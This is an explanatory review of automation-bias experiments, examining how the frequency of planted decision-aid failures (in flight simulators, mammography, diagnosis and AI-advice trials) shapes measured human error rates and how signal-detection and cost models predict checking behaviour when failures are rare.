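# How the frequency of aid failures in experiments affects measured automation-bias error rates

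## Terms, and why experiments make aids fail often

Automation bias is the tendency to rely on a computer's output instead of looking for evidence oneself. It can arise whenever a machine helps a person make a decision, as when a radiologist reads X-rays with software that marks suspicious areas or a pilot flies with a system that warns of faults. Psychologists have studied it in experiments since the 1990s. A review of that work, *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), found the bias in beginners and experts, in individuals and teams, and concluded that training and instructions do not prevent it.

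People outside the laboratory want to use the error rates from these experiments. A hospital that buys detection software, for instance, needs to estimate how often its staff will miss what the software misses. But experimenters usually make the aid fail much more often than it would in real work, because otherwise they would record too few errors to estimate a rate. A participant who has noticed the aid fail five times in an hour may check it more closely than a worker who has not seen it fail for a month. If so, the laboratory error rate is too low for the workplace, but it is hard to know by how much.

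### Two ways to go wrong with an aid

A decision aid is a system that alerts, diagnoses or recommends while a person keeps the decision. In *Automation*, a report to NASA's Ames Research Center, Skitka distinguishes two errors that people make when using a decision aid. In an omission error, the person misses a problem because the aid failed to detect it. In a commission error, the person follows a wrong directive or warning, either without verifying it or despite contradictory information. Verification means checking the aid's output against independent information before acting.

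People who use a spell-checker can make both omission and commission errors. A writer makes an omission error if she types "form" for "from" and sends the letter uncorrected because the program, which recognizes "form" as a word, didn't mark it. She makes a commission error if the program flags the surname "Thorne" and she accepts its suggestion, "Throne". Careful reading would have prevented both errors.

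In *Why are people's decisions sometimes worse with computer support?*, Alberdi, Strigini and colleagues (2009) link these errors to another pair of terms, taken from a 2004 paper by Meyer on hazard warnings. Reliance is doing nothing because the aid gives no alert, and compliance is acting because it gives one. Undue reliance leads to omission errors and undue compliance to commission errors. Neither term implies laziness, and in their own case study of breast screening, the software led some readers into errors even when they said they mistrusted it.

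The experiments estimate the conditional error rate, which is the share of aid failures on which the person errs. In Skitka's first experiment, for example, eighty students flew a simulated aircraft, tracking a target with a joystick while they watched gauges and a map for 100 events that called for a button press. Half of the students had an aid that announced the events, but it stayed silent on six events and gave a wrong directive on another six. Skitka had told these students that the aid was imperfect and that the gauges were always accurate.

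Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six unannounced events, a conditional error rate of 41% for omissions. They followed an average of 3.92 of the six wrong directives, a rate of 65% for commissions. Students without an aid missed an average of only 0.18 of the same six events, or 3%, so most of the omissions by students with the aid came from having it, not from the events being hard to see.

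### From an error rate to a risk

Risk analysts use the human error probability, which a textbook chapter, *Quantifying Human Error Probability (HEP)*, defines as the probability that an error will occur when someone performs a given task. *Use of IDHEAS to Generalize Human Performance Data* (Xing and Chang, 2018), a set of slides by two staff members of the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), defines it as the number of errors of a defined kind divided by the number of occasions for that error in a given context. The NRC's IDHEAS-ECA method estimates such probabilities for probabilistic risk assessment, which calculates how likely an accident is from the chances of the faults and human errors that could lead to it.

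For a person working with an aid, the analyst needs a product of two factors:

P(aid wrong and person errs) = P(aid wrong) × P(person errs, given that the aid is wrong)

The first factor is the failure prevalence, the share of cases on which the aid is wrong. The second is the conditional error rate, the share of those cases on which the person also errs. In Skitka's experiment, the product for omissions was 6% times 41%, or about 2.4 errors per 100 events. If a workplace aid wrongly stays silent on one case in 2,000 and the 41% still holds, the product falls to about two errors per 10,000 cases. Anyone who knows how often the real aid fails can make this substitution.

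Whether the 41% still holds is an empirical question, because the second factor may itself depend on the first. Strigini, Povyakalo and Alberdi (2003), in *Human-machine diversity in the use of computerised advisory systems*, put the problem in an equation for breast screening, where a reader decides with the help of detection software whether to recall a patient. Taking only patients who have cancer, they split the reader's chance of failing by whether the machine succeeded:

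P(reader fails) = P(reader fails | machine succeeds) × P(machine succeeds) + P(reader fails | machine fails) × P(machine fails)

The last term is the two-factor product. The term before it covers cancers that the machine marked but the reader dismissed, which an analyst must also count when judging the whole system.

The conditional error rate can differ between a trial and the field even if nobody behaves differently, because the mix of cases differs. Strigini and colleagues illustrate this with invented but realistic numbers. In their example, the software misses 7% of easy cancers and 41% of difficult ones. Of the cancers the software misses, the reader also misses 18% of the easy ones and 90% of the difficult ones. Difficult cancers make up 20% of cancers in the trial but only 10% in the field, so the conditional error rate is 61% in the trial and 46% in the field. An analyst who has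 the rates for each class of case can adjust for this difference by reweighting them.

A change in behaviour is harder to deal with. Strigini and colleagues warn that altering how often the software fails may alter how much readers depend on it, and so shift the conditional probabilities that the equation treats as fixed. They also give a reason to expect little change in real screening, where the software's misses are already so rare that readers may never see enough of them to notice an improvement. That argument applies when rare failures become rarer, but not when an analyst starts from a trial in which failures were common, because those participants saw enough failures to adapt. They would adapt to the perceived failure rate, which is how often a person believes the aid fails and may differ from the actual rate.

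Some risk data are derived from experimental error rates. Xing and Chang, for example, use an experiment in which pilots handled icing in a flight simulator. The stall rate was 18% when the decision aid's information was accurate and 89% when 30% of it was inaccurate. Xing and Chang use such pairs of figures to derive multipliers for the effect of bad information, here a factor of five. They list the 30% as part of the context of the result. An analyst who applies the factor to an aid that is wrong once in a thousand uses changes that context and assumes that pilots would treat the aid's information in the same way.

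### The person as a detector of the aid's mistakes

If people behave differently when failures are rare, they may have become worse at telling good output from bad, or they may require more evidence before they overrule the aid. Signal detection theory, a method from the psychology of perception, distinguishes between these explanations. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), a framework for human oversight, describes monitoring an AI system as a signal detection task. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (Peh, Dodgson and colleagues, 2026) uses the theory to model tests in which people check an AI's work.

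Take "the aid is wrong" as the signal. Every case then has one of four outcomes:

- a hit, when the aid is wrong and the person catches it;
- a miss, when the aid is wrong and the person goes along with it, which is an omission or a commission error;
- a false alarm, when the aid is right and the person overrules it;
- a correct rejection, when the aid is right and the person accepts its output.

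The hit rate H is the number of hits divided by the number of aid failures, so it equals one minus the conditional error rate. The false-alarm rate F is the number of false alarms divided by the number of cases on which the aid was right. Stanislaw and Todorov (1999), in *Calculation of signal detection theory measures*, give the formulas for the two quantities that the theory extracts from these rates:

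d' = z(H) − z(F)

c = −0.5 [z(H) + z(F)]

The function z converts a proportion into the number of standard deviations from the mean of a bell curve, so z(0.5) is 0 and z(0.9) is about 1.28. Sensitivity, d', is how well the person can tell wrong output from right output, and a d' of 0 means they can't tell them apart. The criterion, c, is how much evidence the person requires before declaring the aid wrong. A higher c brings more misses and fewer false alarms.

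Suppose that a participant catches 70% of the aid's failures and wrongly overrules 10% of its correct outputs. Then z(H) is 0.52 and z(F) is −1.28, so d' is about 1.81 and c is about 0.38. The positive c indicates a tendency to accept the aid's output. If the same person becomes more reluctant to overrule the aid, so that c rises to 1.0 while d' stays the same, the hit rate drops to 46% and the false-alarm rate to 3%. The conditional error rate rises from 30% to 54%, even though the person is no worse at telling good outputs from bad ones. Such a shift is possible when aid failures are rare, because people miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare (the low-prevalence effect).

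Stanislaw and Todorov state that d' is independent of the criterion only if the evidence follows a bell curve for both signals and non-signals, with the same spread in each. They call the assumption of equal spread particularly suspect, and a task with only yes-or-no answers cannot test it. If the spreads differ, a pure change of criterion will look partly like a change of ability.

Papers also differ in what they count as the signal. *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026), which analysed more than 41,000 human decisions in ten datasets where the AI was right 77% of the time, counts accepting correct advice as a hit. Reversing the signal in this way leaves d' unchanged but reverses the sign of c. In most work on visual search, the signal is the target itself. This matches the convention above when the aid is silent, because a silent aid is wrong exactly when a target is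 present. It is the reverse of that convention when the aid has raised an alert, because an alert is wrong when there is no target. An analysis should therefore compute the measures separately for silent cases and alerts. According to *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026), an AI's recommendation can also change how much evidence a person requires, and with it the kind of error they make, which is a further reason to report c as well as overall accuracy.

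### Why researchers plant failures

Researchers can estimate the conditional error rate only from cases on which the aid fails, and these may be a small share of a session. They therefore use seeded failures, which are aid errors that they plant at a rate they choose.

Suppose a researcher wants each participant to meet ten failures. At a failure prevalence of 12%, the rate in a 1993 experiment by Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, this takes about 84 decisions. At 0.1%, it takes 10,000. Skitka's students met an event about every 40 seconds. At that pace, 84 decisions last just under an hour and 10,000 last 111 hours, or nearly three working weeks. If the researcher kept the one-hour session and waited for natural failures at the 0.1% rate, about 92% of participants would finish their 84 decisions without meeting one.

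Even ten failures per participant give only a rough estimate of that person's conditional error rate. If the true rate is 40%, the estimate has a standard error of about 15 percentage points. With one failure per participant, each person's measured rate can only be 0% or 100%, so researchers must pool participants to get a useful estimate.

Small counts particularly distort d' and c. As Stanislaw and Todorov explain, a hit rate of 0 or 1 has an infinite z, and these rates are most likely when there are few trials. One common remedy adds 0.5 to the number of hits and 1 to the number of signal trials before dividing, and corrects the false-alarm rate the same way. A participant who catches ten failures out of ten then gets a hit rate of 0.95 and a z of 1.69, while one who catches the only failure gets 0.75 and a z of 0.67. Both participants caught every failure, so the difference between their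 scores comes entirely from the number of failures the researcher planted.

Researchers who test detection aids often also enrich the cases, including more that contain the target, such as a cancer. Strigini and colleagues describe a trial of breast-screening software in which cancer was far more common than in the screened population, where fewer than 1% have it. They accept that this was necessary to keep the trial reasonably short, but say it may well have affected the readers and distorted the results. Enrichment raises the target prevalence, which is the share of cases that contain a target. It also changes how often the aid fails, by very different amounts for misses and false alarms.

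### Silent failures are rare, false alerts often are not

An aid with 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity flags 90% of targets and leaves 90% of other cases alone. In 1,000 cases with 5 targets, it misses 0.5 targets and raises 99.5 false alerts on average. A person working with it therefore meets a silent failure about once in 2,000 cases and a false alert about once in ten, a difference hidden by calling the aid "90% accurate".

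Now give the same aid an enriched set with 200 targets per 1,000 cases.

| Per 1,000 cases | 5 targets | 200 targets |
|---|---|---|
| Targets the aid misses | 0.5 | 20 |
| False alerts | 99.5 | 80 |
| Correct alerts | 4.5 | 180 |
| Share of alerts that are correct | 4% | 69% |

Silent failures have become 40 times as common, while false alerts have become slightly rarer. Failure prevalence therefore needs a separate figure for each type of error. Skitka's design, with six missed events and six wrong directives in every 100, gives both types a prevalence of 6%. That is 120 times as many silent failures as the aid with 5 targets per 1,000 cases produces, and somewhat fewer false alerts. If frequent failures make people check more, a test at those rates would understate omission errors with that aid and could leave commission errors roughly right or overstate them.

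Alerts are also correct more often in the enriched set, so a reader who follows every alert without checking is right 69% of the time there, compared with 4% in the other set.

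## How often aids failed in published studies, and what participants expected

Researchers who plant failures choose how many to include, whether the failures start with the first case or follow a run of correct outputs, whether to tell participants that the aid can fail, and whether to tell them which of their answers were right. These choices can affect how often participants expect the aid to fail, and published experiments differ on all of them.

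### Skitka's students overestimated the failures

In Skitka's first experiment, the 100 events came in eight flights of a little over eight minutes each, after two practice flights with feedback on performance. Skitka spread the six unannounced events and the six wrong directives evenly over three kinds of event, so the students could not learn that the aid was bad at one kind in particular. Any button press, even a wrong one, counted as noticing an unannounced event, so the 41% omission rate covers only events that drew no reaction. (Skitka gives the aided students' accuracy on these events as 65% in the discussion, but an average of 2.44 misses in six is 59% accuracy.) Only one student followed none of the wrong directives, and 23% followed all six.

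After the flights, the students estimated how reliable the aid had been. On average, they thought it had announced 81% of events and that 82% of its directives had been correct. The true figure was 94% for both, so they perceived a failure rate of 18% to 19%, about three times the actual 6%.

The students can't have reached their 18% estimate by counting the failures they caught. The average student refused about two of the six wrong directives, which would suggest a failure rate of 2% over 100 events. The warning that the aid was imperfect may have raised the estimates. Guesses about a rare event also tend to be too high, because nobody can guess less than zero.

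This overestimate matters when extrapolating from the experiment, because the participants who produced the 41% and 65% error rates reported thinking that the aid failed almost one time in five. Their expectations were further from those of a worker with a dependable aid than the 6% failure rate suggests. Even so, expecting so many failures did not make them check carefully.

Skitka's second experiment again used six unannounced events and six wrong directives, but in four flights instead of eight. If events came at the same pace, each type of failure was twice as common as before, at about 12%. The 144 students worked alone or in pairs and missed an average of 1.85 of the unannounced events (31%). Those with the ordinary instructions followed 3.84 of the wrong directives (64%), almost the same as in the first experiment. Only a group taught about automation bias beforehand followed significantly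 fewer, 2.59 (43%), and that training had no effect on omissions. Omissions fell from 41% in the first experiment to 31%, which could be due to the more frequent failures, the shorter session or the different students.

### Trials of AI advice

Most of the recent trials of AI advice have made failures more common than Skitka did. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a randomised trial in Pakistan, where 44 physicians diagnosed six short written cases with optional advice from ChatGPT. All had taken a 20-hour course that covered the critical evaluation of AI output. Half received unaltered advice, and for the other half the researchers inserted errors into three of the six recommendations. The trial's registration, *Trust or Verify?* (Akhtar and colleagues, 2025), specifies a random order, so about four in five physicians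 in that group had been offered a flawed recommendation by the second case.

The physicians with flawed advice put the right diagnosis first in 76.1% of cases, compared with 90.5% in the other group. These figures average over all six cases, including the three with sound advice. If the groups did equally well on those three, the first group was right on about 62% of the cases with flawed advice, a conditional error rate of 38%. That rate probably understates the effect of reading wrong advice, because only about 70% of the participants consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician.

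A mammography study published in July 2026 used a commercial AI product's real errors, but in a test set where they were very common. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* reports that Yan Chen's team at the University of Nottingham had ten readers interpret 60 cases, first unaided and six weeks later with the AI. The AI missed the cancer in 14 of the 40 cases with cancer and marked something suspicious in 14 of the 20 without. Missed cancers therefore made up 23% of the set, compared with 0.05% in the hypothetical screening example described earlier, where five in 1,000 cases had cancer.

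Where the software missed the cancer, the readers' median sensitivity was 39%, compared with 71% on the same cases unaided. But on the 14 normal cases with false marks, median specificity rose from 21% to 39%, so readers raised fewer false alarms with the wrong marks than without them. The suspicion scores shown with the marks may explain this, because a low score can reassure a reader even though researchers count the mark as an error. On one normal case, the software displayed two marks scored at 35% and one at 10%, and the number of readers who flagged the case fell from six to two.

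Hall (2026), in *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias*, notes that the readers had long experience with mammography but little with AI. They had had no chance to get used to software that is nearly always right. Paola Clauser, a radiologist who wrote an editorial on the study, warned that even experienced readers who are used to good performance might not notice if it changed.

Some researchers keep the aid's first outputs correct. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) describes a 2023 experiment in which Dratsch and colleagues gave 27 radiologists correct suggestions on ten mammograms and then wrong ones on 12 of the next 40. Accuracy was about 80% when the suggestion was right. When it was wrong, accuracy ranged from 20% among the least experienced radiologists to 46% among the most experienced.

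Vicente and Matute (2026), in *Warning people about the risk of AI error mitigates human acquisition*, also kept failures out of the first ten cases, because early errors might have made participants distrust the AI. In three experiments, volunteers judged whether invented tissue samples showed a disease, which depended on whether dark or light cells were in the majority. The simulated AI was wrong on 10 of 60 samples, always those with one particular 60-to-40 mix of cells. In the third experiment, participants who had received no warning about AI errors misclassified 35% of these samples, compared with 4% for people who worked unaided.

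In *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Resnick Samotin, 2026), 236 cadets at the US Military Academy and 702 members of the public of similar age and education identified aircraft as friendly or hostile in ten scenarios. After a first answer, participants usually received advice from an AI or a human analyst and could change their minds. The researchers randomly assigned each scenario to one of nine conditions, four with correct advice, four with wrong advice and one with none. The advice was useless overall because it was as likely to be wrong as right, but participants had little chance to discover this because they got feedback only in five practice rounds.

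Other trials don't control how often the aid errs. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) gave 46 physicians 16 dermatology questions each, with answers and citations from a language-model assistant. Based on the counts they report, the assistant was wrong in 92 of the 736 decisions, or 12.5%. When physicians started with the right answer and the assistant disagreed, they abandoned the right answer 35% of the time.

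Failures were much rarer in the trial described in *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026), where pathologists read cases with and without AI. The AI's prediction was wrong in 120 of 5,264 readings (2.3%). Twelve of those 120 readings (10%) met the researchers' strict definition of harm from adopting a wrong prediction. Trials like this avoid an artificial failure rate, but the rate still depends on which cases the researchers choose. Even 2.3% is 46 times the rate of missed cancers with the hypothetical screening aid.

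### One wrong answer and no history

In a one-shot design, each participant sees a single output, and it is wrong. Monash Business School's *AI blind spot* describes an experiment in which more than 1,300 teachers in Greece each saw a piece of student work with a deliberately incorrect grade, either too harsh or too lenient. Some were told that a fellow teacher had given the grade, and others were told that an AI had. Both groups corrected lenient grades at similar rates, but teachers were less likely to correct a harsh grade if they thought it came from an AI.

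The aid failed on every case these teachers saw, so the nominal failure prevalence was 100%. The teachers could not have known this when they answered, because they had seen no earlier grades from the AI. Their responses reflect what they already believed about AI, which varied with background. Younger teachers, those with postgraduate degrees and those who felt confident with technology were the least likely to challenge a harsh AI grade.

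A one-shot design avoids teaching participants that the aid fails often, but the teachers had none of the experience of a worker who has seen a dependable aid produce hundreds of correct outputs. Single-failure studies give participants some of that experience by placing one failure after a run of correct outputs.

### The designs side by side

The table gives conditional error rates, unless the cell names another basis.

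| Study | Task | Cases per person | Wrong outputs | What participants heard about the aid | Feedback | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skitka, first experiment | Simulated flight | 100 events | 6 missed events, 6 wrong directives | Imperfect; gauges always right | After practice | 41% omissions, 65% commissions |
| Skitka, second experiment | Simulated flight | 4 flights | 6 missed events, 6 wrong directives | Highly but not perfectly reliable | — | 31% omissions, 54% commissions |
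| *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* | Diagnosis | 6 | 3 | 20-hour course on AI | — | About 38% (estimate) |
| Nottingham study, in AuntMinnie | Mammograms | 60 | 14 missed cancers, 14 false marks | — | — | 61% for both types |
| Dratsch and colleagues, in Sánchez | Mammograms | 50 | 12, none in the first 10 | — | — | 54% to 80%, by experience |
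| Vicente and Matute, first experiment | Tissue samples | 60 | 10, none in the first 10 | Nothing, "80% correct" or "20% wrong" | In practice | 29%, 20% or 13% |
| Vicente and Matute, third experiment | Tissue samples | 60 | 10, none in the first 10 | Nothing or a general warning | In practice | 35% or 32% |
| Kahn and colleagues | Aircraft | 10 | 4 in 9 on average | Well tested or still in testing | In practice | 9% of trials (public) |
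| Chanda and colleagues | Dermatology questions | 16 | 2 on average, unplanned | — | — | 35% of answers that were right at first |
| *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* | Lung pathology | 5,264 readings in all | 120 in all, unplanned | — | — | 10%, strict definition |
| Teachers, in Monash Business School | Grading | 1 | 1 | The grade came from an AI or a teacher | None | Higher with AI label on harsh grades |

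### How people come to expect failures

A simple model of learning from experience has a person adjust an estimate after every case:

new estimate = old estimate + α × (outcome − old estimate)

The outcome is 1 if the aid failed and 0 if it didn't. The learning rate α, between 0 and 1, sets how much each case changes the estimate. Suppose α is 0.1 and someone expects the aid to fail 2% of the time. One failure raises the estimate to 11.8%, and it takes 17 correct outputs in a row to bring it back below 2%. Participants who see a failure every eight cases reach the next one before that happens, so their estimates stay high. A worker who sees one every 2,000 cases returns to the old estimate long before the next one.

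The outcome in this formula is what the person perceives. Without feedback, a person counts an unnoticed failure as a correct output, which lowers the estimate. Frequent failures may then teach participants to trust the aid. Consistent with this, participants in Vicente and Matute's first experiment who had been told nothing about the AI's accuracy made significantly more errors on the second five wrong recommendations than on the first five. In the second experiment, 18% of the participants who received no warning reported at the end that they had detected no errors, although they had seen ten.

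How easily people notice an error depends partly on how the aid presents it. In the dermatology trial by Chanda and colleagues, physicians judged whether each citation supported the assistant's answer. When the assistant was wrong, physicians whose own answer had been right abandoned it in 15 of 23 cases if they thought at least one citation supported the assistant's answer, and in 2 of 25 if they thought none did. An assistant that backs its wrong answers with plausible citations could therefore fail often without users noticing.

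Short sessions also provide little evidence about an aid's reliability. *Psychometric Characterization of Silent Reliability Degradation Detection in Automated Decision Aids* uses data from an experiment in which an aid that was 75% or 90% reliable could lose five or ten percentage points without warning. It examines who had reported a change after 20 to 100 trials. A drop from 90% to 85% adds an average of one error per 20 trials, which is less than the number of errors varies by chance. Even someone who noticed every failure would need thousands of cases to distinguish an aid that fails once in 1,000 cases from one that fails once in 10,000.

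Researchers can instead tell participants the error rate at the start. In Vicente and Matute's first experiment, one group read that 20% of the AI's recommendations were wrong, and another read that 80% were correct. The true figures were 16.7% and 83.3%. When the AI's advice was wrong, the first group misclassified 13% of the samples and the second group 20%, compared with 29% in a group that read neither statement. The only significant difference was between the "20% wrong" group and the uninformed group, in the second half of the AI-assisted phase.

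The groups' estimates of the AI's error rate did not follow the same order. The uninformed group made the most errors, even though its estimate of 22% was closest to the truth. The group that read that the AI was "80% correct" estimated 35%, compared with 27% for the group that read the same fact as a 20% error rate. A statement about errors may therefore make people more careful without predictably changing their estimates.

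A general warning that AI can be biased and make mistakes cut errors from about 30% to 17% in the second experiment. In the third, which had a similar design, the error rates during AI assistance were 35% without the warning and 32% with it, which was not a significant difference. Kahn and colleagues found that cadets changed their answers in 8.5% of scenarios when they read that the adviser had undergone extensive testing, and in 4.6% when they read that testing was still under way. The description made little difference to members of the public.

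Within a group, people who think the aid fails more often seem to err less. In the third experiment by Vicente and Matute, participants who followed more of the wrong advice also tended to rate the AI as more accurate, with a correlation of 0.37. Skitka's table shows a similar pattern, with a correlation of −0.44 between the estimated share of wrong directives and commission errors, although the accompanying text gives the opposite interpretation. Neither result establishes that expecting failures makes people careful, because careful people also find more failures, which would produce the same correlation.

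### Why the rates cannot be pooled

Averaging the error rates in the table, or plotting them against failure prevalence and extending the line towards zero, would be misleading because the choice of how to define harm can change the result more than failure prevalence does. The lowest rate based only on wrong outputs, 10%, comes from the lung pathology trial, where failures were rarest, so a plot would make rare failures look safer. But that trial also used a strict definition of harm, which may explain the low rate.

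Chanda and colleagues' trial yields three correct figures that could each pass for "the error rate when the AI is wrong": 35%, 66% and about 18 percentage points. The AI gave wrong answers in 92 cases. In 48 of these the physician had started with the right answer, and in 17 of those the physician gave it up, which yields the 35% in the table. In the other 44 the physician started and ended with a wrong answer, so physicians ended up wrong in 66% of the 92 cases. They had been wrong in 48% before they saw the advice, so it added about 18 percentage points.

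The 9% from Kahn and colleagues uses a different denominator, 1,592 trials, which is about as many as the public had with AI advice, correct or wrong, in the easier scenarios. If the advice was correct in half of them, the rate for wrong advice alone was about 18%. The 9% also leaves out people who started with a wrong answer that the wrong advice confirmed.

An analyst could compare the studies by subtracting the error rate of people who worked unaided. The increase was 38 percentage points for omissions in Skitka's first experiment, 32 for missed cancers in the Nottingham study and 31 for the unwarned group in Vicente and Matute's third experiment. These increases are similar, although these failures made up 6%, 23% and 17% of cases respectively. Failure prevalence may matter little within this range. The similarity could equally be a coincidence, because Skitka's students were busy with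 a joystick, which may have raised their omissions by as much as more frequent failures would have lowered them.

Each rate applies to one combination of task, case difficulty, instructions, feedback, order of failures and failure prevalence. An average over the studies would describe none of these combinations, and it would change whenever somebody published another study with an unusual design. To isolate the effect of failure prevalence, researchers have to vary it while holding the rest constant, as Melina Kunar and others did in some experiments on computer-aided detection.

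## Theory: how rarity should change checking and acceptance

When an aid rarely fails, people may still check its output but require stronger evidence before overruling it, or they may stop checking. Either change raises the share of failures that go uncorrected. Incentives and the aid's design affect the two changes differently, so an analyst needs to know which one occurred to extrapolate an error rate.

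### How much evidence it takes to overrule the aid

Signal detection theory can describe how people decide, and it also gives the criterion an ideal observer would choose. Maniscalco, Charles and Peters (2024) stress in *Optimal metacognitive decision strategies in signal detection theory* that a criterion is optimal only for a stated goal. The simplest goal is to make as many correct decisions as possible, with both kinds of mistake counting equally.

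Let p be the chance that the aid is wrong and x the strength of the person's evidence that it is wrong. When the aid is right, x follows a bell curve centred on −d'/2. When the aid is wrong, x follows the same curve centred on +d'/2. Both curves have a standard deviation of 1, so any given x is e^(d'x) times as likely to arise when the aid is wrong as when it is right. Before looking, the odds that the aid is wrong are p/(1 − p). Bayes' rule multiplies the two:

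odds that the aid is wrong, given x = e^(d'x) × p/(1 − p)

The ideal observer overrules the aid when these odds exceed 1. Setting them equal to 1 and solving for x gives the optimal criterion, where ln is the natural logarithm:

c = ln[(1 − p)/p] / d'

The observer misses a failure when the evidence falls below c. The share of failures missed is Φ(c − d'/2), where Φ, the inverse of z, converts a number of standard deviations into a proportion.

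For an observer with a d' of 2, the optimal criterion is 0 if the aid is wrong half the time, and the observer misses 16% of failures. When the aid is wrong 12% of the time, the criterion rises to about 1.0 and the observer misses 50%. At 1%, it rises to 2.3 and the observer misses 90%. The share of correct outputs that the observer overrules falls from 16% to 2.3% and then to 0.05%.

At a prevalence of 1%, an observer who misses 90% of failures makes only 0.95 mistakes per 100 cases. One who kept the neutral criterion of 0 would make 16, nearly all by overruling correct outputs.

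Rarity matters more when failures are hard to recognise, because d' divides the logarithm. At a prevalence of 12%, an ideal observer with a d' of 3 misses 20% of failures, and one with a d' of 1 misses 93%.

In most real work, the two mistakes have different costs. Maniscalco and colleagues add a term for this. Let Q be the cost of overruling a correct output divided by the cost of accepting a wrong one:

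c = (ln[(1 − p)/p] + ln Q) / d'

If accepting a wrong output is ten times as harmful, Q is 0.1 and the observer with a d' of 2 misses 2% of failures at a prevalence of 50%, 12% at a prevalence of 12% and 56% at a prevalence of 1%. High stakes therefore lower the error rate at every prevalence, but rarity still raises it. The distance that the criterion moves between two prevalences doesn't depend on Q, so an analyst can calculate it without knowing how participants weighed the two kinds of error. From 12% to 1%, the distance is 1.3.

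The p in these formulas is the chance that the particular output the person sees is wrong, so silence and alerts need separate values. With the screening aid described earlier and a realistic five targets per 1,000 cases, about 0.06% of silences and 96% of alerts are wrong. In the enriched set, with 200 targets per 1,000, about 2.7% of silences and 31% of alerts are wrong. An ideal observer with a d' of 2 would miss 79% of the silent failures in the enriched set and almost all of them in the realistic one. But the share of false alerts the observer followed would fall from 28% in the enriched set to 0.5% in the realistic one.

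### People move the criterion less than they should

People usually fall short of the optimal shift. Zheng, Xue and colleagues (2026), in *Type-1 and type-2 decisions feature computational noise of similar magnitude*, had 319 people judge which of two squares contained more dots. When a cue indicated that one side was three times as likely to be correct, participants' median criteria were 70% to 79% of the way from neutral to the optimum, depending on the side and on whether the cue came before or after the dots. When the cue instead indicated three times the reward for one answer, the medians were only 28% to 41% of the way.

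A shift fraction, k, can express this shortfall. It is the actual change in the criterion divided by the optimal change, so it is 0 for someone who doesn't adjust and 1 for an ideal observer. With equal costs and a neutral criterion at a prevalence of 50%, the criterion becomes:

c = k × ln[(1 − p)/p] / d'

The table gives the share of failures missed when d' is 2.

| Failure prevalence | k = 0 | k = 0.5 | k = 0.75 | k = 1 |
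|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 16% | 16% | 16% | 16% |
| 12% | 16% | 31% | 40% | 50% |
| 1% | 16% | 56% | 77% | 90% |
| 0.1% | 16% | 77% | 94% | 99% |

With only half the optimal shift, the error rate still rises from 31% at a prevalence of 12% to 56% at a prevalence of 1%. An analyst who assumes that the laboratory rate also applies outside the laboratory is implicitly assuming no shift (k = 0).

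Overconfidence could explain part of the shortfall. In *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2026), online participants classified statements as true or false with the help of an AI's probability estimates. When the AI was confident, participants would have been right more often if they had followed it. Agarwal and colleagues attribute this almost entirely to participants' excessive faith in their own information, not to distrust of the AI. In the formula, a person who believes their d' is 3 when it is really 2 divides by 3 instead of 2, which gives a k of 0.67.

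Feedback and financial incentives don't necessarily lead people to respond optimally. *Dubious decision evidence and criterion flexibility in recognition memory* describes experiments in which people judged whether they had studied an item before, with little or no memory to go on. One kind of error had serious consequences in the task, so they should have nearly always given the safer answer. In the first experiment, they still made that error at least 25% of the time on average, even though they received feedback after each trial and were admonished for that error. Performance was similar in the second experiment, which used a financial penalty.

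It is uncertain whether k stays the same as failures become rarer. Zheng and colleagues tested only odds of three to one, whereas an aid that fails once in 1,000 cases has odds of 999 to one. Lynn, Wormwood and colleagues (2015), in *Decision making from economic and signal detection perspectives*, point out that, under prospect theory, people give very low stated probabilities too much weight. People who read that an aid fails once in 1,000 cases might therefore adjust less than a constant k implies. But workers usually learn an aid's failure rate by using it, not by reading it. A negative k is also conceivable, because people sometimes widen their idea of what counts as a problem when problems become rare (prevalence-induced concept change).

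In *Suboptimal but intact integration of Bayesian components during perceptual decision-making in autism*, a study with visual patterns and unequal base rates, participants' criteria fell further short of the optimum when the patterns were fainter. This doesn't show that weak evidence also lowers k. Fainter patterns lower d', which moves the optimum further from neutral, so a constant k would produce the same result.

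### Whether to check at all

The calculation so far assumes that the person has looked at the evidence. Looking takes time, and a person may reasonably skip it if it is unlikely to find anything. Let s be the chance that a check catches an error, L the loss avoided by catching it and C the cost of the check. Checking pays when

p × s × L > C

and so the threshold prevalence, below which it doesn't pay, is

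p* = C / (s × L)

Suppose a check takes two minutes and catches 80% of errors, and each error caught saves ten hours of later work. Then p* is 0.42%, or about one output in 240. At a failure prevalence of 12%, a two-minute check saves 58 minutes on average. At 0.1%, it saves about half a minute, so a person who wants to save time should accept every output unchecked.

If people always accept the errors that they don't check, the conditional error rate depends on only two numbers:

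conditional error rate = 1 − v × s

Here v is the verification rate, the share of wrong outputs that the person checks. If s is 80%, someone who checks 90% of wrong outputs errs on 28% of them, and someone who checks 10% errs on 92%. The formula overstates the error rate if some mistakes are so obvious that people notice them without checking.

For one person doing identical tasks, v should drop from 100% to zero as p falls below p*. Across people and cases with different costs, v should fall more gradually, as p passes one threshold after another. Error rates may therefore stay flat over a wide range of prevalences and then rise steeply as failures become rarer. Errors increased over unaided work by similar amounts in Skitka's first experiment (6% prevalence), the Nottingham study (23%) and Vicente and Matute's third experiment (17%). This would be expected if all three prevalences were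 above most participants' thresholds. In that case, the similar results would not show that the increase would be the same with an aid that fails once in 2,000 cases.

People can also choose how deeply to check. *Delegation and Verification Under AI* (2026) models verification as a cost that rises with the chance of detection, because a quick look finds the obvious errors and finding the others may require recomputing a result or consulting an expert. Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, works out how long a person should search if the time needed to find an error is exponentially distributed with a mean of κ minutes. Below a threshold prevalence, which Lijo writes as q†, the person shouldn't search at all. Above it, the best search time is

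κ × ln(p / q†)

and the search misses a share q†/p of the errors.

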